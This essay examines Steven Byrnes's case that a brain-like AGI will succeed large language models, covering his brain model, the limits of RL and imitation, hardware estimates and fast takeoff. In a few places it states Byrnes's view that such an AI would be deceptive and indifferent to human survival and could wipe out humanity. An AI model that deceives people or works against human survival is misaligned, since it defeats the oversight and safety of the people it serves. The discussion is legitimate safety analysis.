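# Steven Byrnes's argument that brain-like AGI will follow large language models

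## What Byrnes means by brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes uses the term "brain-like AGI" for a future AI that gets its abilities from the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can, like people, work out how to do things it does not yet know how to do. Byrnes, a physicist by training, is an AI safety researcher in Boston and a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a non-profit that funds science. He set out the idea in 2022 in a fifteen-part series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, and returned to it in June 2025 in two posts, the first titled *Foom & Doom 1*.

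By his reckoning, more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance treat large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. He disagrees, and his disagreement consists of five claims that could be true or false separately:

1. LLMs will never reach superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all domains.
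2. A different learning algorithm, the kind the brain runs, can reach it, and sooner or later someone will discover that algorithm.
3. The new kind of AI will need very little computing power, perhaps one gaming graphics card.
4. It will go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most.
5. Unless someone finds a way to give it good motives first, it will be deceptive and indifferent to whether people live or die.

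One commenter had spent years in a lab that modelled the cortex and shares much of Byrnes's picture of the brain. The commenter's position was roughly that brains hold the recipe for AGI, but that AGI probably won't arrive suddenly.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that brain-like AGI will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", which means between 2030 and 2050, though he adds that nobody knows. He was still adding notes to the post in July 2026 and had not changed those numbers. To support the early date, he points out that LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that people working on a cheaper kind of AI would not have to wait for anyone to build huge data centres. The later date reflects how long a good idea can go undiscovered. One commenter objected that if LLMs stall, there is no reason left to expect AGI soon, since neuroscience is an old field and has not found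 the brain's core algorithm. Another answered that training runs on the scale of a human lifetime's computation had only just become cheap, but thought that this and similar reasons should not by themselves lead anyone to put the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%.

### How LLMs learn

The contrast he draws depends on how developers train LLMs. In the first stage, pretraining, they start with a network whose settings are random and show it an enormous body of text. They repeatedly adjust the network by small amounts so that it gives more probability to the word, or piece of a word, that came next in the text. The resulting network can continue almost any document in the manner of the people who write such documents.

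Developers then fine-tune the model on example answers that people have written. They also ask people which of two answers is better, train a second network to predict those preferences, and use its scores as a reward that pushes the LLM towards answers people like. Since about 2024, a further stage called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) has grown in importance. The LLM attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must pass certain tests, and the training strengthens whatever reasoning led to a correct answer.

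Byrnes calls both pretraining and the training on written examples imitative learning, because they turn observed human output directly into the model's own output. Human feedback and RLVR are reinforcement learning (RL), in which a reward signal shapes behaviour and there is no example to copy. He thinks nearly all of an LLM's power comes from imitative learning. But he uses "LLM" to cover all these stages, along with images, tools and the software around the model, so a heavily modified LLM that reached superintelligence would still refute him.

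### The brain model

Byrnes divides the brain according to where its contents come from. One part, the Learning Subsystem, is mainly the cortex (the brain's folded outer sheet), along with the striatum, the cerebellum and some other regions. He estimates that it makes up about 96% of the human brain by volume. It learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are garbage at birth and become useful only as experience changes its connections. Genes supply its learning algorithm and large-scale wiring, but not its content, such as the concept of a kitchen.

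The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits in detail, and those circuits produce hunger, pain, flinching and the rest of an animal's innate reactions. It has no concept of a kitchen either, and never acquires one. This makes motivation puzzling, because a hungry person finds the thought of walking to the kitchen attractive, yet the circuits responsible for hunger cannot represent a kitchen.

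Byrnes's solution is a loop. A part of the cortex that he calls the Thought Generator produces a thought, such as "I'll walk to the kitchen", using a learned model of the world that includes where the kitchen is and what the fridge contains. Other learned circuits, the Thought Assessors, convert the thought into a short list of predictions in terms the Steering Subsystem can use: how well this will turn out, whether it calls for saliva, whether it will hurt. The Steering Subsystem combines these predictions with information from the body, such as low blood sugar, and rates the thought as good or bad. If the rating is good, the thought stays and the person gets up; otherwise, the thought fades and the Thought Generator produces another. A few minutes later, when the person has made a sandwich or found the fridge empty, the Steering Subsystem sends the Thought Assessors a signal that reflects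 what happened, and they adjust so that their next predictions are more accurate.

Engineers would recognise most of this. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, a May 2022 post summing up the series' key claims, Byrnes likened the safety-relevant parts of such an AI to "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning with a multi-dimensional value function". The actor uses a learned model of the world to propose plans, and the critic judges them with a value function, a learned estimate of future reward. The reward comes from a reward function, a fixed rule that scores what has just happened. The brain's reward function evolved, but programmers would have to write one for the AI.

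The textbook method for training a critic is temporal-difference learning. Call the agent's present situation s and the next one s′. V(s) is the critic's current estimate of the value of s, r is the reward received on the way from s to s′, and γ (gamma) is a number a little below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The critic's error is then

error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and training moves V(s) by a fraction of that error, the learning rate.

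Suppose the hungry agent is at its desk, thinking of walking to the kitchen. Its critic assigns this situation, including the plan, a value of V(s) = 6, and standing in front of the fridge a value of V(s′) = 10. The walk brings no reward, so r = 0. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 6 = 3, and with a learning rate of 0.1, the value of being at the desk with the plan in mind rises from 6 to 6.3. The plan already looks better, though the agent hasn't eaten yet. If the fridge's value stays at 10, repetition raises the estimate towards 9, where the error would be zero. About 22 repetitions close nine-tenths of the gap.

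Byrnes departs from this rule in two places. His critic has many outputs instead of the textbook's single number, and each output learns from its own correction. For example, the assessor that predicts salivation learns from whether saliva was actually needed. The Steering Subsystem weighs these predictions against the state of the body, so the kitchen plan can score badly after lunch without any relearning.

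Byrnes also departs from the textbook rule on what the main assessor estimates. In the textbook rule, V estimates the current reward plus the discounted value of everything that follows. Byrnes leans towards a rule that switches between two modes. Most of the time, the Steering Subsystem defers to the assessor's estimate, and the assessor learns from its own slightly later estimates, much as in the example. When something innately important happens, such as the first mouthful of food, the Steering Subsystem overrides the estimate with its own value, and the assessor learns to predict that value. Under this rule, V is closer to a forecast of the next significant reward than to a sum of all future rewards.

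### What the term leaves out

Byrnes's definition excludes several things that sound brain-like. Spiking neural networks imitate the electrical pulses of real neurons, but a program could run the brain's learning algorithm without pulses, and a spiking network could run a different algorithm. Byrnes also sets aside evolutionary search, in which a computer would find an intelligent design through random variation and selection. People developed every large-scale learning algorithm in AI so far, from the perceptron of the 1950s to the transformer used in today's LLMs, by thinking and experimenting, and he expects the next one to come the same way.

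Brain-like AGI need not have any human drives, unlike a whole brain emulation, which would copy a particular person's brain into software, including that person's memories and drives. In *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, an April 2025 interview from the Future of Life Institute, Byrnes distinguishes between "social-instinct AGI", whose builders would give it something like human social drives, and "controlled AGI", whose builders would choose its motives to suit their purposes.

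The builders would not have to understand the whole brain either. In the May 2022 summary, Byrnes compares what they need to know to knowing how to train an image-recognition network, which is far easier than understanding everything about the trained network. AI developers will never need to understand the brainstem circuit that contracts the right muscles for vomiting, for example.

Byrnes considers MuZero a closer existing analogue to brain-like AGI than any LLM. MuZero is a DeepMind program from 2019 that mastered Go, chess, shogi and a set of Atari games without being given the rules. It learned its own model of each game, used the model to look ahead, and evaluated the predicted positions with a learned value function. An LLM first learns to imitate the people who wrote its training text, whereas MuZero had no human games to imitate and learned whatever moves earned reward, however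 odd they might seem to a person. If brain-like AGI is like MuZero in this respect, its safety depends heavily on the choice of reward function.

### Whether such an algorithm exists

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so Byrnes argues from the brain itself. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes that the cortex is "more-or-less" one uniform learning algorithm, with about 100 million repeating units of six or so layers each. The human genome has some three billion letters at two bits each, so the specification for the entire body, including the brain, takes up less than 800 megabytes. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design went on to invent farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. People can also take up industrial design or learn to pilot a new remote-controlled robot without any further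 evolution. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that LLMs lack it.

The premise about uniformity is open to dispute. Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean reported in *The atoms of neural computation* (2014) that neuroscientists had reached no consensus on whether a single repeated cortical circuit exists. They suggested that the cortex might instead combine a broad array of elementary operations. Byrnes's fallback argument is that the brain's design has to fit in the genome, whether or not the cortex is uniform. One commenter replied that some of the design might lie outside the genes, in the machinery of the cell and the womb. Byrnes answered that the genome specifies that machinery too, which seems right. But this size limit is loose. As another commenter noted, the genome has ample room for twenty separate innovations, each hard to find, and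 an algorithm with twenty parts is "simple" only compared with a whole brain.

A different commenter pointed out that a brain alone invents very little. It needs five to fifteen years of upbringing among adults it can copy, and feral children do not grow up to do science. Byrnes replied that bright children with a library will teach themselves, and that deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical language when they had none around them. He did reword a sentence of the post, which now claims only that a correct theory of the cortex *could* be turned into a simulation with human abilities, given a suitable training environment, among other things. He expects that environment to be easy to provide, with some virtual blocks to stack and free access to the internet. The objection does little to weaken his argument, since a future AI could learn from human culture too.

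One objection is that someone should have found the algorithm by now. Byrnes associates it with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher known for arguing that AI progress will be gradual. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but he gives examples of some that did, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. The suitcase is a weak parallel, because nobody was spending billions of dollars to find a better one. Causal inference is a closer match. For decades, researchers were widely confused about when they could use data to tell causation from correlation, until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed a simple framework based on diagrams of what influences what.

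He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859 that was still unproved when he wrote in June 2025, despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that a long wait need not mean the answer is complicated, since many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a great deal of work to find. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought Byrnes had answered a weak version of the objection. Greenblatt accepted that the algorithm may well exist, but he questioned whether it would arrive suddenly, since people would build poor versions of it before good ones.

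Another reply to the existence proof is that machine learning may already have found most of the algorithm. A commenter who disclaimed any professional knowledge of neuroscience deferred to Beren Millidge, a researcher who knows both neuroscience and machine learning and has written that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter argued that we might not recognise a familiar algorithm if neurons implemented it in an unusual way. The commenter added that several designs quite unlike the transformer, including RWKV and Mamba, match its performance without substantially exceeding it, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. Someone else answered that equal performance could just as well mean that all these designs share a limitation.

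Byrnes's evidence on this point is the state of neuroscience, where dozens of theories of what the cortical layers do contradict one another and the simulations based on them are toy models. This shows that nobody understands the cortex, but not that it works on principles foreign to machine learning. The brain's existence cannot settle that question by itself, because it proves that general intelligence is possible without showing how much the brain's method differs from machine learning.

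The last objection is that LLMs are missing something, but that it lies outside the cortex. A commenter who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, thought that the cortex and transformers do roughly the same thing, since both build a giant predictive model of the world. In the commenter's view, LLMs lack any equivalent of the regions below the cortex, and AGI would be "some extra stuff stapled to an LLM". Elsewhere in the thread, Byrnes addressed the idea of adding brain parts to LLMs. He holds that the cortex is the key component, and that the others are either irrelevant to LLMs or, like temporal-difference learning, already known to LLM developers and used where they help.

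The first half of that answer restates the point in dispute, though his brain model explains why he would say it, because it puts competence in the Learning Subsystem and leaves the Steering Subsystem to supply drives. The second half is somewhat persuasive, since developers have had decades to borrow such ideas. If the commenter is right, however, AGI will develop from existing LLMs, which already have large computing bills and many users, and it becomes much harder to see why AGI should arrive cheaply or without warning. AGI may also be neither brain-like nor based on LLMs. Greenblatt puts the probability of brain-like AGI below one half even if AGI turns out to be very different from an LLM.

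## Whether large language models will stop short

Byrnes's first claim, in *Foom & Doom 1*, is that LLMs will not reach superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", even with images and video added to their training, RLVR, better software around the model or anything else. He declines to argue for this claim. He adds that he could be wrong, that he doesn't want to discourage anyone from preparing for superintelligent LLMs, and that the world will probably find out quite soon whether he is right.

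In other posts, Byrnes supports the claim by arguing that LLMs get nearly all their ability from imitating people, and that they cannot keep building up new knowledge in their weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) as a person does over a career.

### Where the ability comes from

In *Foom & Doom 2*, the second of the June 2025 posts, Byrnes asks why an AI that does something skilful produced that particular output. For a current LLM, he thinks the answer is 99% that a person would have written something like it in similar circumstances. The other 1% is later training. He supports this with a made-up example, in which someone asks an LLM for a difficult proof. Each doubling of the chance of success counts as one bit:

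| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| Human or AI feedback | 1% | 3 |
| RLVR | 30% | 5 |

Pretraining supplies 156 of about 164 bits, or 95%, a little less than 99%. But the share depends heavily on the starting figure. A network with random weights picks each token (a word or piece of a word) more or less blindly from perhaps 100,000, so its chance of producing ten particular tokens in a row is 10⁻⁵⁰. If the proof were a thousand tokens long and only one wording counted, pretraining's share would exceed 99.9%, but much of that would reflect spelling, grammar and notation. The calculation shows that later training works on something pretraining has already built, but not how far later training can go.

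Byrnes made a longer case in July 2026. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, whereas RLVR only gives it a signal for whether a whole attempt, often thousands of tokens long, came out right. He estimated that if RLVR took up half of all training computation, it might still convey only 0.01% of the information. He accepted that RLVR matters, but compared it to an elephant in the room and imitative learning to Mount Everest.

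One commenter replied that some bits matter far more than others. A model needs many bits to store which bun each bakery is known for, but perhaps very few to store a better way of reasoning; a complete RL algorithm with all its refinements fits in 500 lines of code. Byrnes basically agreed but pointed out that pretraining shapes goals as well as facts. Another commenter asked why companies would devote a fifth or more of their computation to RL if it did so little. Byrnes answered that RLVR makes a small change that companies badly want. The only way to get it with less computation, he said, is to copy the outputs of a model that already has it, which cannot advance the state of the art.

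He also changed a heading in the post to say that RL's "information content", rather than its "contribution to LLM capabilities", is orders of magnitude lower per hour of computing. The correction is right, but it weakens his case because the 0.01% estimate no longer bears directly on what LLMs can do.

Byrnes's next piece of evidence is the chain of thought, the text in which an LLM works through a problem before answering. RLVR generally doesn't score the wording of that text. If RL had been the main influence on the model, he would expect the wording to drift towards what looks like random tokens, yet it remains mostly readable. A commenter objected that readable text can hide new internal concepts, since mathematicians also have insights without words and then write them down in ordinary terms. Byrnes replied that he was claiming only that RLVR cannot have *totally* transformed a model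 whose notes people can still follow. He contrasted such a model with a teenager who takes up number theory and years later writes notes her younger self couldn't have understood at all.

He also cites three experiments in which models without RLVR come close to models with it, but he warns against relying on them because they used open models that are now outdated. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They gave each model many attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The RLVR-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the models without RLVR solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a large base model (an LLM fresh from pretraining) scored about nine points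 higher than its RLVR-trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because when the researchers read the reasoning behind a base model's 25 hardest successes on a set of school problems, they found at least one sound derivation for 24 of them. In another run, training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

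Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, improved a base model's answers without training it. Their program has the model write an answer, picks a random point in it, and has the model rewrite everything from there. It then chooses between the old and new versions based largely on the probability the model assigns to each as a whole. It raises these probabilities to the fourth power, so an answer twice as probable counts sixteen times as much. On 500 competition mathematics problems, this raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% for RL. On programming problems, it scored 57.3%, compared with 53.7% for a model whose RL had used only mathematics. The method used roughly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

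However, Karan and Du got much of that improvement from low-temperature sampling, a standard setting that makes a model favour its most likely next token. It scored 69.0% on the same mathematics problems. Their own method also does not clearly help on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a trial with a four-billion-parameter base model on the AIME, a difficult American school competition. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the method scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling, while always taking the most likely token scored 11.1%. On 30 problems from 2025, the method did about as well as taking the most likely token.

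In a third experiment, reported in *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made thousands of copies of a trained model, each with different random noise added to its weights. They kept the 50 copies that did best on some practice problems and combined their answers to new problems by vote. In models of up to eight billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat standard RL methods given the same amount of training computation. They concluded that a large pretrained model lies close to many versions of itself that are good at particular tasks, so almost any search will find some. But part of the gain came from better-formatted answers, and using 50 models takes 50 times as much computation per answer.

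If base models already know the individual reasoning steps, RL may mostly teach them when to use each one. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) supports this with an experiment in which steering base models towards particular reasoning mechanisms on about 5–12% of tokens closed most of the gap between a base model and its RL-trained counterpart. Byrnes takes this account of RL as his default. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a theorem showing that, under its assumptions, RL amplifies every strategy that works on the training problems and broadly preserves the base model's habits.

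Other results suggest that RL can teach a model new abilities. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) reports that RL taught a model to answer unseen questions by linking four or five facts, and describes this as a new ability to combine what it knew. The most direct evidence comes from *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA ran RL on a small model for much longer than usual. The trained model solved some tasks every time that the base model never solved, however many attempts it was given.

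Byrnes doubts that this shows new solution paths. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is far too many to run. If RLVR raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will solve the whole problem 36% of the time. The trained model then seems to have a new ability, although the base model could already make each step.

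This is a good explanation of where such an ability comes from, but it does little to show that LLMs will stop short. Big projects are long chains of steps, and a training method that raises the chance of success from one in 10²⁰ to 36% removes a very large obstacle. Any ceiling would have to come from steps that the model never takes. Byrnes thinks it is still an open question whether automatic checks alone could lead an LLM to ideas far from anything people have thought about. RL has done this in board games, where AlphaZero, a predecessor of MuZero, surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of 72 hours. Byrnes says only that RLVR isn't doing anything like that with LLMs today.

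### Learning that accumulates

Byrnes argues for a permanent limit on LLMs in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a 2026 post. He uses "continual learning" to mean the kind of change that turns a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert. He thinks people underrate what this involves, and that many treat it as a memory problem to be fixed with better notes or a longer context window (the text a model can take in at once). No set of notes, he argues, would turn the 15-year-old into the expert. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes imagines sealing real geniuses in a datacenter for the equivalent of a century. They would come out with whole new sciences, and he thinks that LLMs with fixed weights would not.

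To explain why, he imagines training a transformer to imitate another program as that program learns the Atari game Breakout, going from random play to expertise over a million rounds, and then freezing the transformer's weights. To continue the imitation, the transformer would have to reproduce, in its temporary activity alone, what the other program did by changing its own weights a million times. Byrnes grants that a transformer can mimic a few such changes, but he sees no practical way to find out what millions of them would produce except to carry them out, which means running the learning algorithm itself instead of imitating it.

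He also proposes an experiment that nobody has run. He would train an LLM on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window, and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer. He predicts that it will fail because an LLM passes each token through a fixed number of layers, too few for a long sequence of ideas that build on each other, such as matrices, matrix multiplication and eigenvectors. It then processes the next token with the same weights and the same textbooks, whereas a human student changes as she reads.

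A commenter replied that an LLM can write down what it has just worked out and read it back, so its reasoning can go much deeper than one pass through the layers allows. Byrnes answered that such notes are just another textbook, which the model has to understand from scratch each time. The commenter thought RL might teach a model to write explanations that its own early layers could absorb quickly, and added that AI research may not need learning on this scale, since statistics and machine learning are already in the training text. Someone else worried that ten years ago the same argument would have ruled out tasks that take an expert eight hours, which LLMs now do. Byrnes doesn't count those tasks as learning, because he says a person who had read two billion lines of code could do eight-hour programming tasks without learning anything new.

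Byrnes's argument about frozen weights is plausible, and the linear algebra experiment would be a fair test of it. But developers don't have to leave the weights frozen. They could have an LLM solve problems, train it on its best solutions, and repeat. Byrnes accepts that this would be a real continual-learning algorithm but believes it would never produce useful new concepts. He hasn't argued for that belief. When a commenter cited a recent system that seemed to make mathematical progress much as people do, he pointed out that it relied on a program for checking proofs, which human mathematicians managed without for centuries. Elsewhere in the discussion he wrote "Time will tell!" and stopped arguing the point.

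This leaves a large gap, because an LLM that retrained itself would still be an LLM by Byrnes's broad definition. He warns readers not to take the post as proof that LLMs can't scale to superintelligence. His "not ever" therefore depends on a belief about self-training that he has stated but not defended.

### The evidence of 2026

Byrnes expects LLMs to do best where they have human work to imitate and answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits that expectation. On three of four measures, progress sped up when models trained to reason at length appeared, and those models improved two to three times as fast as others. These three measures all lean towards mathematics and programming. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of earlier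 data for comparison. The timing also makes it hard to treat RL as a minor ingredient, even though developers began letting models think for longer at about the same time.

Mathematics has produced the most striking results. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Byrnes had suggested 17 months earlier that even billions of dollars might not be enough to prove it. He can no longer use that example, though the proof doesn't refute a prediction, because he had made no forecast about LLMs. It also makes any confident claim about what today's AI cannot do look riskier.

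In July 2026, Byrnes had responded to earlier AI mathematics, chiefly an internal OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946. He wrote that mathematicians who read such a result learn something new in the way that one learns a stranger's name, because it fits into concepts they already have, whereas the number theory of the past 200 years takes a student many years to absorb. By this standard, the Riemann proof would count against him if it rests on ideas that specialists must study for years, but not if it is an ingenious combination of known methods. The standard is reasonable for superintelligence, but most professional mathematicians never meet it either.

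AI agents have improved similarly at paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

Byrnes's benchmark is much harder. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he asks for an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it to $1 billion a year in revenue, with no human intervention. If people were like current AI, he writes, they could do pieces of this but would need angels to assign the tasks and keep the project on track. In a freelance project, the client has already decided what needs doing, so even a perfect score on the index would not meet his benchmark. Still, scores on the index show no sign yet of a ceiling.

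The benchmark is also so distant that LLMs could change the world a great deal without reaching it. Byrnes admits that he finds it hard to turn his view into concrete predictions. He is confident that LLMs will never wipe out humanity and then go on to advance science by centuries and colonise the galaxy. He is less sure whether they could wipe out humanity without surviving afterwards, but he leans towards no.

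Byrnes doubts that LLMs will discover the algorithm that leads to superintelligence if they fall short of it themselves. He expects them to help researchers find the next paradigm in much the same way that Google and the programming library PyTorch have helped.

Two results from October 2026 bear on this question. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and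 Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

The contrast is roughly what Byrnes would predict, since choosing among experiments draws on known ideas, while a new method may need an idea that nobody has written down. But Epoch AI's result comes from two models and one method, and the TasteVal trend suggests that such results will go out of date quickly. Byrnes's fallback is that he isn't sure he cares who discovers the new algorithm, because the danger he worries about begins once it exists. He may be right about the danger, but if LLMs can do much of the searching, his range of 5 to 25 years could be too long.

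## How little computing power and research it would take

Byrnes expects the new algorithm to need very modest hardware. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that a human-level AI working at human speed will need something like one consumer gaming GPU (graphics card), and that the same card could train it from scratch. He also estimates that training will take a thousandth of the computation developers used to train LLMs in 2022. He refers readers to his earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), rather than defending these figures in *Foom & Doom 1*.

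### From synapses to a graphics card

In the earlier post, Byrnes assumes that an AI running the brain's algorithm shouldn't need more computation than the brain does. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal once every one to ten seconds, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals per second. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose report Byrnes builds on, allowed 1 to 100 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) for each signal. Byrnes chooses 1, partly because some of what a neuron does with its inputs looks to him like simple logic. This gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card of the time, can perform 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second.

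Byrnes considers this a generous upper limit. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly or simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing it, and the simulation takes vastly more work. For the same reason, he would cut the brain figure by perhaps another factor of 100, though he doesn't justify that number. He was 75% confident that one 4090 could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, assuming a mature algorithm, about three years after the method became widely known.

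Byrnes also uses humans to estimate how much more computation it would take to train such an AI than to run it. Raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as that engineer uses in a year of work. By one estimate he cites, the equivalent ratio for LLM-like systems is several hundred million. He has no good explanation for the difference. But if the human ratio holds for brain-like AGI, almost anyone able to run it could also train it.

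The estimate is weaker on memory. Byrnes originally argued that the brain's synapses store only about 10 gigabytes of information. In June 2024 he raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a man reputed to have memorised at least 9,000 books. He kept his headline figures, although a 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and AI, thinks memory would raise the training requirement to around 1,000 GPUs. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* added that a 4090 reaches its top speed only when multiplying dense grids of numbers, whereas few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment. These are good reasons to doubt that a single card would be enough, but even 1,000 GPUs would be a small cluster by the standards of LLM companies.

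### How long training would take

Byrnes doesn't calculate a training time from his thousandfold figure, but dividing the computation required by a chip's speed gives an estimate. GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the numerical precision common in training. Ryan Greenblatt uses a higher figure, roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, for the computation in a human lifetime.

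| Hardware | 2 × 10²² FLOP | 3 × 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ten H100s at full speed | 23 days | 11 months |
| Ten H100s at 40% of full speed | 58 days | 2.4 years |
| One RTX 4090 at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second | 7.6 years | 115 years |

Byrnes expects training to take "maybe a couple weeks", and he imagines researchers using ten H100s "or whatever". That roughly matches the 23 days in the table's top row, but large training runs typically get only 30–55% of their chips' rated speed, which would stretch the 23 days to between six and eleven weeks. For a single consumer card, he says "many months". Going by the table, it would take several years, though a 4090 can run up to about ten times faster on dense, low-precision arithmetic, which would cut this to about nine months.

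These corrections don't weaken Byrnes's case much, because two months is still very short. Greenblatt's larger number matters less than it seems to, because a developer can rent more chips. He put the price of a lifetime's computation at about $200,000 in 2025 and expected it to fall to around $30,000 within five years. A start-up could pay either sum, but it would lack an algorithm that learns as much from that computation as a person does.

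*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a June 2026 post, argues that training an AGI will probably take at least 1,000 times more computation than the best consumer GPU can provide. People seem to learn from far less data than AI does. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train on billions of miles. The post attributes most of this gap to causes other than a better learning algorithm, such as the teenager's nearly two decades of experience with the world and a brain far larger than any network that fits in a car's computer. It adds that most known ways to learn from fewer examples require more computation per example. EfficientZero V2, a descendant of MuZero, beats the average human score across a set of Atari games after two hours of play, but it does so by planning ahead and repeatedly going back over its old games.

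Byrnes replied that he bases his estimate mainly on how much computing the brain does, not on how little data it needs. He added that deafblind people are basically as intelligent as anyone else, although they miss nearly all the usual sensory data. The reply is fair, but the two sides still disagree about what a synapse is equivalent to in an LLM. The post counts each of the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses as at least one adjustable number. At four bits each, those numbers would fill 75 terabytes, or 750 times Byrnes's revised allowance. Neuroscientists don't yet know which figure is closer, so 75% confidence looks too high for the claim about a single gaming card, though not for the broader idea that a mature algorithm could run on cheap hardware.

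### From unimpressive to superhuman

Byrnes doesn't expect the new algorithm to be easy to develop, but he thinks almost all the work will come before it impresses anyone. Once it does something that looks like a step towards AGI, such as helping with AI research or just seeming intelligent, he expects superintelligence to take only another 0 to 30 person-years of research, or at most two years for a team of fifteen. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI agents take over AI research. By his reading, the same progress takes millions of person-years in that scenario.

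He expects the change to take between zero and two years of calendar time. At the low end, a single training run would pass both marks, perhaps in the same week. Developers could choose to go slowly, but he thinks this would add months at most, and only if one group had a long lead and kept its methods secret.

His main reason is that, unlike LLMs, this kind of AI can't start by copying people. It would have to build its own understanding, and Byrnes thinks any obstacle serious enough to keep it from superintelligence would also have kept it from being useful at all. He compares it to AlphaZero, which began with random moves. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, he says, but making it strongly superhuman takes very little more.

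He also thinks AI could go well beyond the human level. Developers could give the AI more neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, or have many copies pool what they learn. One objection is that developers would use these advantages early to compensate for a poor algorithm, leaving little to add later. Byrnes answers that a gradual takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets an AI do impressive things but still keeps it below superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck, he expects them to find the missing tricks in the 100,000 or so existing papers on how the brain works.

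This route doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of a takeoff as the effort going into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. In *AI 2027*, the difficulty is high and rising, but automated researchers increase the effort even faster. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low once someone has the right algorithm, so he thinks ordinary human effort would be enough. He accepts that AI might then improve itself, but he thinks the most important change will have happened before AI is good enough at research to do so.

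### Weaker versions first

Greenblatt expects poor versions of the new AI to come before good ones. If he's right, someone may combine an early version with LLMs, and it will probably first become useful on a very large computer, where brute force can make up for its flaws. He expects someone with a large cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He also argues that AI with a simple core can still take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, he says, yet researchers took many years to get them this far.

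He also proposes efficiency as the bottleneck that Byrnes couldn't think of. An early brain-like AGI might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts. Using his own estimate for a lifetime, that is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 15 times the computation used to train GPT-4. Few organisations could afford it, and matching the brain's efficiency would take time.

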